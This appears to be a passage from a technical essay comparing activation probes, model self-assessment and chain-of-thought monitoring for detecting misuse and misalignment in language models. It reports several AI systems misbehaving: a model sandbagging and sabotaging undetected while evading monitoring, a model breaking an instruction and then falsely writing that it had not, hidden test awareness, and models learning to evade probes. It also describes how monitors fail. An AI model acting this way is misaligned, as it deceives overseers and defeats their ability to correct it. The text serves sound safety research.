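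In the language-model version, the researchers averaged the activations of a randomised BERT, another early model, over 300 film-review sentences. A probe could still predict better than chance whether a review was positive. The randomised model had learned nothing about sentiment, but different words produced different activations, so a probe could learn which words tended to appear in positive reviews.

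A useful baseline for a monitor is the accuracy of a probe on a randomised copy of the same model. If the probe is only slightly more accurate on the trained model, it is probably detecting words. Randomising only some layers, or using a copy from partway through training, can show where the useful information comes from.

Neither control shows whether the model uses the information. That requires a causal test such as amnesic probing, which removes the probe's direction. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to BERT and found that a probe's accuracy on a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered to the model's predictions.

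Removal can mislead as well. In the secret-instruction example, w·w = 5. For a deceptive conversation without an instruction, w·x = 1, and removing the probe's direction gives

x′ = (0, 1) − (1/5) × (2, 1) = (−0.4, 0.8)

The probe's score is now 0, but 80% of the deception entry remains, so the model would probably go on deceiving. The test has correctly shown that this direction is mostly something other than deception. But for a deceptive conversation from the training data, w·x = 5, and

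x′ = (2, 1) − (5/5) × (2, 1) = (0, 0)

Removal erases both entries here, so the deception might well stop. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the probe had found what the model uses to deceive, because flaws in the data can distort a causal test as well as the probe.

If a behaviour continues after a direction is removed, researchers may make the opposite mistake and conclude that the model hadn't been using that direction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that another pathway may take over after the removal.

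A 2026 online forum post proposes removing a probe's direction from the model as a routine "necessity check" for safety probes. In the post's experiments on refusal and sycophancy, some directions detected a behaviour well and could steer the model towards or away from it, but removing them had no useful effect. One person ran these experiments informally on four model families, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

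### Does a monitor need a causal direction?

A monitor needs a signal that reliably correlates with harm, but that signal doesn't have to cause the harm. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that being able to detect deception in a language model doesn't always mean being able to control it. It also cites work in which the direction for recognising a subject was at right angles to the one for refusing to discuss it. A probe on the first direction could be an excellent monitor for that subject even if changing the activations along it never made the model refuse. Gupta and colleagues likewise accept that a direction can still be useful for detection when an attempt to steer a model with it fails.

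A direction that causally affects a model's behaviour can still be a poor monitor. The model might use the same direction to help with an attack and to recognise one, which would cause false alarms. It might also produce the harmful behaviour in another way, which the probe would miss.

Causal evidence gives some reason to expect the link between what a probe reads and how the model behaves to hold in new situations. If a model cannot carry out a kind of deception without using certain information, a probe that reads this information should keep working when the topic and phrasing change. If the probe instead reads a correlate that works for unknown reasons, the operator can rely only on the tests it has passed.

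The evidence an operator needs depends on how they use the probe's score. Gupta and colleagues consider behavioural evidence enough to justify monitoring and further investigation, but they want causal evidence for claims that a system will remain highly reliable under distribution shift. By this standard, an operator could reasonably use a well-tested correlate to choose which exchanges get a second check, but would need far more evidence to declare a model safe because the same probe did not flag anything. Even a correlate that has passed every test may stop working, because attackers or training can change the model's activations, so accuracy on fixed data overstates robustness.

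## When is reading activations better than reading text?

A probe is worth running only if it adds something to monitors that read text, such as classifiers that read conversations and language models that read an agent's chain of thought. Probes are cheaper, can flag problems sooner, and may detect information that is missing from the model's text. Text monitors handle unfamiliar kinds of harm better and can produce explanations that a person can check. In October 2026, Anthropic described a text method that adds very little to the cost of running a model. Lower cost is therefore a weaker reason to use probes than it was, and their value now depends more on whether activations reveal information that the text doesn't.

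### Cost and delay

Because probes reuse the monitored model's activations, they need far less computation than text classifiers. They also need very little memory. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that multiplies an activation by a single stored direction. For the open model Qwen3-8B, that direction is a list of 4,096 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at four bytes each. A text classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

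A probe takes this little compute only if the developer builds it into the software that runs the model. The researchers ran their monitor separately, so at each step it had to rerun the model on the entire conversation to recover activations the model had already computed. Customers who use a model over the internet usually receive only text, so they can't run a probe at all.

A built-in probe can also flag a problem before the model finishes its answer. *AERIC* (2026), which proposes a monitor for harmful dialogue, uses the term "same-pass" for monitors that use only what the model has computed so far, without running it again or consulting another model. A text classifier is slower, which matters a lot when an agent is about to delete a company's files but little when a person will review the conversation the next day.

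### Self-assessment

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude judge its own conversations. After each of Claude's responses, software adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason. Users don't see the assessment.

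The method takes little extra compute because it reuses computation Claude has already done. To write a token, a transformer's attention needs certain vectors, called keys and values, for every earlier token. Software stores these in the "KV cache" so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. When the instruction arrives, the cache already covers the conversation, so Claude processes only the new tokens. If the conversation is 5,000 tokens long and the instruction and assessment total 50, Claude processes 1% more tokens. A separate classifier can't use Claude's cache because it has different parameters, so it has to process all 5,000.

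According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, self-assessment added less than 2% to the computation on live traffic. This weakens the cost argument for probes. Suppose a developer spends $100 running a model. A separate classifier that adds 25% costs $25, self-assessment costs less than $2, and a probe costs about 10 cents if it adds 0.1%, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assumed. Using a probe saves $24.90 if it replaces the separate classifier, but less than $1.90 if it replaces self-assessment. The probe is still much cheaper than self-assessment in relative terms, but few developers would accept a noticeably worse monitor to save 2%. Anthropic's whole probe cascade adds roughly 1% to the computation, which is in the same range as self-assessment.

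Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier. At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of high-priority conversations. These percentages measure agreement with the classifier, so they don't count harmful requests that both miss, and the share of all harmful conversations that self-assessment catches may be lower. The figures also can't be compared directly with those for Anthropic's probes, which detect help with weapons rather than misuse in general.

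A 1% false positive rate is far too high for automatic bans, because harmful conversations are so rare that most flags would probably be false. According to the Chinese article, Anthropic therefore has software group the flags by organisation every night, and its safety team looks at accounts that received several high-priority flags in one day. This also helps with misuse spread over many conversations. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

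Self-assessment seems to have two further advantages over probes. First, it improves as models improve. 凤凰网 reports that across four model sizes, the share of harmful conversations caught at a 1% false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. (The 96% and Fable 5's 78% probably come from different sets of conversations.) Second, it can recognise kinds of harm that were not in its training. Anthropic trained versions without any examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud, and they caught almost as many of these cases as before. A probe trained to detect weapons requests has no obvious way to recognise fraud, so the developer would have to collect examples and train another probe.

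However, self-assessment required training. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate, and reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for correct ones. A developer who asked the same question of a model without this training might get worse results.

Self-assessment is also a poor way to stop attacks as they happen. When Anthropic tested it for real-time blocking, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. According to the Chinese article, blocking shows attackers which messages set off the monitor, so they can keep rewording them. A probe that blocks messages gives attackers the same feedback. Anthropic uses self-assessment only to flag conversations for review, as Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports, and relies on other safeguards for blocking.

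### What self-assessment asks of the model

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment relies on the model that produced an answer to report it. If a prompt has persuaded Claude that a harmful request is legitimate, that prompt is still in the conversation when Claude judges the request. A small external classifier understands less, but it hasn't been persuaded by the prompt. O'Shei expects companies to use both self-assessment and fixed controls that the model's arguments can't change.

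The objection partly applies to probes too. A probe reads the same model's activations, and a prompt that makes the model treat a request as innocent may also change those activations. But a probe doesn't depend on the model's own report. If Claude represents a request as fraudulent but is following an instruction to call everything safe, its self-assessment would fail, but a probe could still flag the request.

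The difference matters more for misalignment than for misuse. Claude has no obvious reason to lie about a stranger's fraud, but a model that has hidden a backdoor in its developer's code would have to incriminate itself to answer honestly. Using a different model as the judge doesn't fully solve this. Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026 that AI systems assigned to assess other models had themselves shown misaligned behaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

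The two approaches are similar. Hollinsworth and colleagues' sabotage probes also add a question after each of the agent's actions, but the software fills in the answer and the probe scores the activations. A developer who already processes the extra tokens could collect both the model's verdict and a probe's score on it. If the verdict is that nothing is wrong but the probe's score indicates a problem, a person should review the action. It is uncertain whether the probe would catch real problems that the verdict misses, because the evidence comes mostly from models that researchers had told or trained to misbehave.

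### Why hard tasks need written steps

The best argument for reading a chain of thought is that models need it. In his 2025 talk on white-box control, Nanda pointed out that a ten-step plan would be much easier for a model to work through one step at a time than all at once before writing a word, because the model has only a fairly small number of layers.

Before a 50-layer model writes anything, it can do at most 50 layers of dependent calculations, however long the prompt is. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer and allows another 50, so a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens allows a sequence 50,000 layers long. The chain of thought also serves as memory, since the model can look up an intermediate result instead of working it out again. If a model has to write down the steps of a difficult attack, a text monitor can read them.

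The argument for monitoring the chain of thought is weaker for easy tasks. Nanda wasn't sure whether a chain of thought is more like a person's thoughts or like the notes a person takes while making a secret plan. If it is like notes, a model could leave out the incriminating parts when a task is easy enough to do without writing them down. He expected chain-of-thought monitoring to break eventually, because a model can easily realise that people will stop a plan they can read. Some developers also train the chain of thought to look nice, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. He still favoured using it, because a monitor can be useful without being perfect.

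### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, shows some of the changes Nanda expected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model in September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it sandbagged on tests without being detected and sometimes committed sabotage undetected.

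The decline appears in more than one kind of task. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths, even when the monitor had the full context. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper calling chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

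OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits Nanda's argument but is only partly reassuring, because some harmful acts need very little reasoning. A model can sandbag by giving a wrong answer to a question it could have answered correctly, and it can make a program insecure by changing a single line.

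OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. But if the monitor that raised those flags relied on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. A measure that doesn't depend on the model's writing would help separate the two explanations. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought, though it doesn't name probes.

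Future models may also reason less in words. The news site Forkast reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which generally means running some of a model's layers several times before it writes each token. If the 50-layer model in the example ran all its layers ten times per token, it could run 500 layers in a row without writing anything. Nanda was especially worried about models that would pass vectors instead of words from one step to the next, because nobody would know how to read their reasoning. A text monitor would have little text to read, but a probe could still read the activations, although its developer would have to find where the new design kept the useful information.

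### Test awareness that models don't write down

Better evidence that activations contain unwritten information comes from a method that turns them into text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces the method, which uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes an explanation of it. The other receives only the explanation and tries to reconstruct the activation. If h is the original activation and h′ the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared distance

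loss = ‖h − h′‖²

The researchers report the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction recovers:

share recovered = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report values between 0.6 and 0.8. Nothing in the loss requires the explanation to be true or even readable. To make it readable, they first trained both copies on summaries of text and then penalised the explainer for drifting too far.

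Unlike a probe, the method needs no labels for the property of interest, so it can reveal things the researchers weren't looking for. Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4.6 to find out whether the model suspected it was being tested. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the method's explanations showed signs of test awareness in 16% of cases, although Claude never mentioned it in writing. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and below 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

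The way Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted these cases makes errors a concern. They took explanations for 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if a grading model found test awareness in any of them. If the errors were independent, a false positive rate of only 0.35% per explanation would be enough to flag

1 − 0.9965⁵⁰ = 16%

of transcripts. But the same procedure flagged hardly any ordinary conversations, so random errors can't explain the result. It also flagged two of 50 internal coding transcripts, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. When the researchers rewrote test scenarios to make them more realistic, measured awareness fell. They acknowledge that nobody can observe what the model actually believes, and some explanations may reflect only that the text looks like a benchmark.

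A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers realise. If so, researchers who read only what a model writes would trust safety tests more than they should.

Other examples concern what drives an answer. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations did. The researchers then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the explanations, turned the difference between the two versions into a direction and added it to the activations. Claude gave odd numbers much more often, which suggests that the explanations had identified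 something that influenced its choice.

In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, then added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The explanations suggested that it was trying to mislead whoever graded the work, though its written output contained no such reasoning. A text monitor could still have caught this, because the macro and the false statement were both in the code. The formula in the odd-number experiment was also available as text, in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly concede that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all the tests they used to compare their autoencoders.

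Natural language autoencoders can't replace probes in a live monitor. They write hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens each, explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 3 million tokens. The explanations also contain invented details. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that they are about 64% accurate for general topics and 24% for specific quotes or numbers. Researchers therefore look for themes that recur across tokens and check them by other means. The method supports the case for probes by providing evidence that activations contain information missing from the text, but it doesn't show whether a linear probe can read that information reliably.

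### The dispute over added value

Nanda warned against assuming that white-box methods are safer. He recommended starting with the simplest approach, such as asking a language model, and trying something more complicated only if that fails. Prompting had solved the last two problems his team tried. He also pointed out that comparisons can be unfair when researchers have spent a year improving the white-box method and no time on the text method. This concern applies to Anthropic's test of its autoencoders on a model with a hidden motive. An AI auditor found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with the autoencoders and in less than 3% without them, but more work on ordinary questioning might narrow the gap.

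The commenter on *The Case for White Box Control* who expected developers to need both probes and weaker, trusted models saw no clear evidence that probes would work on the problems text monitors find hardest, such as sandbagging. The commenter expected this to be difficult to test, but didn't consider the idea hopeless and wanted more research. Results since then are mixed. The AI Security Institute's probes easily beat a text monitor at detecting sandbagging in a small model but struggled with a larger one.

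This doubt matters more than the average accuracy of probes, because what a probe adds depends on the cases that the text monitor misses:

extra share caught = share the text monitor misses × share of those the probe catches

Suppose a text monitor catches 90 of 100 acts of sabotage, and a probe alone catches 60. If the probe catches six of the ten that the text monitor misses, the two together catch 96. If it catches only one of those ten, they catch 91. A probe that caught only 20 acts, including eight of those ten, would raise the combined total to 98. This probe would be the most useful of the three alongside the text monitor, although it would rank last if the probes were compared by how many acts each catches alone.

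Probes and text classifiers make somewhat different mistakes when they monitor for misuse, so there is reason to expect some benefit from adding a probe. The benefit is much harder to calculate for misalignment, because researchers need confirmed cases that the text monitor missed. When a model sandbags without showing it in the text, researchers usually know only because they told or trained it to sandbag. This makes a probe's performance hardest to measure in the cases where it could add the most.

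### Conditions that favour each method

| Situation | Method to favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One known kind of misuse, heavy traffic and a need to stop answers midway | A probe, with a text classifier to check its alarms | The probe can score every token at almost no cost, and the classifier removes most false alarms |
| Varied or new kinds of misuse, where review can wait | Self-assessment by a capable model | It needs no separate detector for each kind of harm, and it gives reasons |
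| An agent doing a long task near the limit of its abilities | A chain-of-thought monitor | The model probably has to write down intermediate steps |
| A customer without access to activations | A separate text classifier | The customer has only the text |
| Possible sandbagging or simple sabotage by the model | A probe alongside a text monitor | The model may write nothing revealing, though probes are unproven here |

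These choices could change if developers train a model's chain of thought to look harmless, or if the model does more of its reasoning without words, because a chain-of-thought monitor would then be less useful even on hard tasks. If a model update shifts a probe's scores and nobody has time to retest the probe, a text classifier is safer because it doesn't depend on the monitored model's activations.

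The choice also depends on what happens after an alarm. A probe's score is enough reason to pause an agent for a few seconds or run a second check, but banning a customer or withdrawing a model calls for evidence that a person can examine. A text monitor can point to a suspicious passage and give a reason for flagging it. That reason may not be what actually produced the verdict, but a reviewer can check it against the conversation. After a probe raises an alarm, someone has to look for the evidence, and they may find none if the model left no trace in its text or actions.

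## What research would make probes more reliable?

Better tests and more realistic training data would probably improve probes more than new designs. Design changes have fixed specific faults, such as the failure of averaging on long prompts, but the remaining performance differences between good designs are mostly smaller than the drop on unfamiliar data. Better tests are also needed to measure how much a probe adds to a strong text monitor, which is still largely unknown for misalignment.

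### More varied training examples

The simplest remedy to try for probes that learn the wrong cue is more training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on between 3,000 and 153,000 examples, and the probes were still getting better at detecting sabotage by agents at the largest size. But the weapons probe built by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues stopped improving once it was trained on about a quarter of the available exchanges. This may be because the weapons probe had only one subject to learn, whereas sabotage by agents was very different from most of Hollinsworth and colleagues' training data.

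Each of the smaller training sets drew equally on all 28 kinds of example, so the experiment tested whether more examples help but couldn't show whether more kinds do. To test that, researchers could train probes on 20,000 examples each, vary the number of kinds from 4 to 24, and test every probe on the same four kinds, all excluded from training. If performance rose with the number of kinds, developers should collect examples of new kinds rather than more examples of familiar ones.

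### Text written by other models

A model's own misbehaviour is rare, so developers would like to train probes on text from other models. But if every lie in the training data came from another model and every honest answer came from the monitored one, the probe could learn to detect unfamiliar text rather than lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues guarded against this by adding text from other sources to the kinds of example where models had written their own lies.

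The probes detected sabotage in the agents' own work even though, for most of the models probed, none of the training text was written by the model itself. Even simpler data may be enough to detect harmful answers. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's reasoning whether its answer would be harmful, and found that examples built from templates were sufficient, so new data did not have to be generated for each model.

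So in some cases, probes can be trained on text from elsewhere instead of a model's own behaviour. It is less clear whether this works for detecting misbehaviour that nobody asked for, since the agents in the sabotage tests were following instructions. Also, only 5.5% of Hollinsworth and colleagues' examples contain reasoning, while current agents often reason at length. Researchers could test this directly by training two probes on the same topics and number of examples, one using the monitored model's own text and the other using text from other models, then comparing them on unrequested reward hacking. If the two did equally well, developers could share one large dataset and only record new activations for each model.

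When real examples are scarce, a language model can write variations of them. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) found that adding these variations could help about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but that adding too many made the probe worse. By that estimate, ten confirmed cases of misalignment plus variations could train a probe about as well as twenty confirmed cases alone. The paper tested probes for spam and dishonesty, so the next step is to train a probe on confirmed cases from one real incident and test it on cases from another.

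### Hard negatives

Hard negatives have not yet solved false alarms on legitimate work. Google's selected probe still flagged many harmless security questions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues suggest generating examples that teach classifiers the boundary between harmful and harmless content, and using training data that better represents real traffic.

Pairs of examples with similar wording but different labels would be especially useful, because a probe can't separate them by vocabulary alone. But the two versions have to differ in something that determines whether the request is harmful. If the harmless version only adds a claim that the user has permission, the probe may learn to classify requests with that claim as harmless, even though anyone can make it.

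Researchers could add 100, 1,000 and then 10,000 hard negatives to the same training set. They should measure false alarms on hard negatives from a separate source, and also missed attacks, because a probe could reduce false alarms by giving everything in the field a lower score. The new data would have helped if false alarms fell while the share of attacks caught stayed the same.

### Fairer and larger tests

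Many tests make probes look better than they would be in use. Some set the threshold on the test data, and others give the text monitor less information than the probe. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) is a good model for avoiding the first problem because it sets weights and thresholds on development data and scores the test data only once. It uses probes to predict whether an agent's next message will leak protected information, reading the last activation before the agent starts to write, and compares them with a text monitor and a classifier on the same cases and labels.

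Tests also need many more harmless sessions. If a monitor raises no false alarms in n independent harmless sessions, we can say with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. Hollinsworth and colleagues' SHADE-Arena test had only 700 sessions in total, including the ones with sabotage.

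### A benchmark for coding agents

The following benchmark would measure whether a probe improves on text monitors for coding agents. The probe would have to detect unauthorised actions, in which the agent changes a file, edits a test or sends data in a way the task's written permissions don't allow. Software can check most actions against these permissions, so labelling them doesn't require guessing the agent's intent.

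For each of three open models from different developers, the test set would contain:

| Condition | Sessions with an unauthorised action | Ordinary harmless sessions | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the development data | 400 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Ten times as many steps | 400 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| New programming languages and tools | 400 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Misbehaviour trained into the model | 400 | 1,000 | 0 |
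| Misbehaviour nobody asked for | 400 | 1,000 | 0 |

In the first three conditions, the unauthorised actions come from agents instructed to do a hidden task. In the last two, the harmless sessions come from the same models doing the same kinds of work without breaking the rules, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the model or the task. The hard negatives are sessions where the user permits something that would usually be a violation, such as rewriting the tests.

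A team could build and run the benchmark in six steps:

1. Write at least 3,000 different tasks, each with a list of permissions, and run the agents in isolated environments. Repeated runs of one task are not independent, so calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks.
2. Give every competitor the same development data, containing only short sessions, one programming language and instructed misbehaviour. Keep all the test tasks secret.
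3. Include strong text baselines: a language model that reads the agent's instructions and actions, another that also reads its chain of thought, the agent's own self-assessment and a text classifier trained on the development data. Add a probe on a randomised copy of the model to reveal how much words alone can explain.
4. Set each threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless development sessions, then freeze it. Do the same for each combination of a probe and a text monitor, so that adding the probe doesn't increase the permitted number of false alarms.
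5. Score the test set once. Report the share of violations caught in each condition, the share caught before the action took effect, and the actual false positive rates for ordinary sessions and hard negatives.
6. Run authorised red-teaming separately against the text monitor, the probe and the combination. Give the testers equal time and access, and count partial as well as complete successes so that there are enough events to compare.

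If the actual false positive rate is 0.1%, the 30,000 harmless sessions in the first three conditions would produce about 30 false alarms, enough to place the rate roughly between 0.07% and 0.14% if the sessions were independent. With 400 violations in each condition, two monitors could differ by about 7 percentage points by chance. The probe could reasonably be considered a success if adding it catches at least 10 percentage points more of the violations in both of the last two conditions, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. If it fails that test, developers may do better to spend the money on text monitors.

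### Automated searches for better designs

Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for a probe that works better on unfamiliar data. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, using the best versions so far as examples. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The final design had a weighted error of 2.5%, compared with 3.5% for the attention probe. The researchers estimate that the search closed about half the gap between the attention probe and the best possible performance.

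Kramár and colleagues' search for better probe designs improved the measures it optimised but sometimes worsened others. Its objective left out known jailbreaks, and an early design from the search missed 42% of them, compared with 2.4% for the original attention probe and 11% for the final design. Some of the apparent progress also came from lucky random starting values. In a related search for test attacks, the software initially counted a server crash as a success, and AlphaEvolve exploited this. The researchers recommend tracking extra measures that the search doesn't optimise and running small searches before large ones.

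Those problems make a good benchmark even more important, since an automated search will exploit any gap in it. The search would be a clear success if its best design beat the best human design on kinds of data that neither the search nor the researchers had seen.

The main alternative to a better probe design is training on long prompts, which takes 22 times the resources of training on short ones because so much data has to be moved. For a model with activations the size of Gemma 3 27B's, a million-token prompt produces about 10.8 gigabytes of activations at a single layer. The activations for the full training set don't fit in the memory of the processors doing the training, so software has to keep swapping parts of them in and out. Searching over 2,500 designs with long prompts would take the same resources as 55,000 short-prompt trials.

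A less demanding option might be to train on short prompts and use a few hundred long ones only to choose between the finished probes. Google's results suggest that better validation data would help. The table gives the weighted error for typical random starting values, for the best of 100 sets chosen using validation data, and for the best of the 100 chosen using the test data. Nobody could use the test data to choose in practice, but the last figure shows what better selection might achieve.

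| Probe | Typical | Chosen with validation data | Best on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled linear | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 20-head attention, scored with MultiMax | 7.6% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 2.9% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Google's selected probe | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

The table fits the earlier finding that design matters more than starting values. Choosing among starting values reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points on average, but most of that reduction came from two unstable designs. (The paper's text gives the lowest typical error as 2.5%, but its detailed results give 2.7%.) A developer should therefore settle the design first and then try several starting values.

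### Spending more computation on doubtful inputs

A linear probe does the same small calculation for an obvious case and a difficult one. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, propose a probe that can do extra work when it is uncertain. It starts with the usual weighted sum and adds terms that capture combinations of features:

logit = b + w·x + Σ_k Σ_r λ_{k,r} (u_{k,r}·x)^k, with k from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64

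Here x is the average activation over the prompt, each u is a direction and each λ is a weight. Suppose one entry of x reflects explosives and another reflects step-by-step instructions. A linear probe can only add the evidence from each. The k = 2 term can also include their product, which is large only when both are present. The probe can therefore distinguish instructions for making explosives from a history of explosives or a recipe for bread.

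The researchers fit the linear part first and freeze it, then fit and freeze each new term in turn, so the probe can be used after any number of terms. After each term, the software applies the sigmoid to the total so far and stops if the score is below a limit τ or above 1 − τ. With τ = 0.2, a linear logit of 0.4 gives a score of 0.60, so the software continues. If the next term adds 1.5, the score rises to 0.87 and the software stops and returns "harmful".

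Oldfield and colleagues tested the probes on WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts. They report F1, which combines precision P with the true positive rate R as 2PR/(P + R). They used a random part of the training data for validation and a separate set of prompts for testing.

| Monitored model | Linear, validation | Polynomial, validation | Linear, test | Polynomial, test |
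|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.8 | 98.3 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.8 | 97.6 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.4 | 98.1 | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.1 | 97.2 | 83.2 | 84.5 |

The polynomial's extra terms raised the test score by 0.04 to 1.35 points, though Oldfield and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 10% for particular kinds of harm on some models. Scores were about 10 to 13 points lower on test data than on validation data. On Qwen, the polynomial gained almost two points on familiar data but nearly nothing on the test data.

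Stopping early brought the average compute close to that of a linear probe while keeping most of the accuracy. However, this saves very little in a real system. On Gemma 3 27B, the extra terms have about 1.4 million weights and need about 2.8 million operations, while the model itself needs roughly 54 billion for every token, so a developer could run all the terms on every prompt with little added compute. A stronger reason to use such a probe would be if it sent fewer harmless exchanges to a second, more compute-intensive classifier without missing more harmful ones. An experiment on unfamiliar traffic could measure this.

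### When a nonlinear probe is worth using

A nonlinear probe is worth its extra variance when it beats a linear probe on unfamiliar data by more than the performance gap between good and bad starting values. Google's selected probe meets this standard for long prompts, but the 20-head design in Google's table doesn't, because it did worse than the linear probe with typical starting values.

The benefit of replacing a linear probe with another design depends heavily on the task. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on public datasets with the small model Gemma 2 9B. On judging everyday moral questions, an attention probe raised the median AUROC from logistic regression's 0.83 to 0.94, but on the eight other datasets they list, the gain was at most about 0.04. The number of tokens a probe reads can matter as much as whether it is linear. On Kimi K3, Hollinsworth and colleagues' linear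 probes did much worse than designs that read many tokens, and small neural networks reading a single token closed only about half the gap.

More flexible probes also need more data. Oldfield and colleagues expect theirs to overfit small training sets without stronger constraints. A developer with 50 confirmed examples of sabotage should probably start with a linear probe.

### Long agent sessions

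An agent can cause harm through many small steps that each look acceptable, so a monitor that scores each step separately may miss the pattern. Combining evidence over time should help. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, probes that combined readings across a model's reasoning had an average AUROC of 0.919, while readings from a single token barely separated harmful from harmless cases.

A standard method from industrial quality control can do this across an agent's steps. It keeps a running total S:

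S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the probe's score for step t, scaled so that harmless steps average 0, and k is the score the operator tolerates at each step. Suppose k is 0.5 and the alarm goes off when S reaches 5. A session in which every step scores 1 will raise an alarm at the tenth step. A single score of 4 raises S from 0 to only 3.5, and seven steps that score 0 bring it back down to 0. A monitor that flagged any single step above 3 would miss the first session and raise a false alarm in the second.

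The running total would also flag a legitimate security engineer whose steps each score 1, so the training and test data need whole sessions of legitimate security work as hard negatives. If a user spreads the work over several sessions, the operator has to keep a running total for the account.

Tests should measure when a probe catches a rogue agent as well as whether it does. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes StepShield, a benchmark that measures both for monitors. Researchers could test probes similarly by building sessions in which no single action breaks a rule but the sequence does, such as copying a secret file in small pieces. To pass, the probe would have to catch more of these sessions before the last step than a text monitor reading the whole record.

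### Whether to train models on probe scores

Developers could use a probe's score as a training reward to make a model less likely to do what the probe detects. This could help because some behaviour is easier to measure from a model's activations than from its text. However, the model might learn to evade the probe while continuing the behaviour.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are deceptive and a probe catches 90% of them, so it flags 9% of all answers. After training, it flags 1%. The model may now deceive in only 1.1% of its answers, with the probe still catching 90% of them, or it may deceive as often as before, with the probe catching only 10%. The developer can't distinguish these cases by the share of answers flagged, and needs a different measure.

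The best evidence in favour comes from *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire paper on reducing false factual claims by Gemma 3 12B. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each is false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each doubtful claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores serve as a reward.

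The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text written by the model in training. The model in training can therefore affect its reward only by changing what it writes. It could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy, but hiding information in its own activations would not increase its reward.

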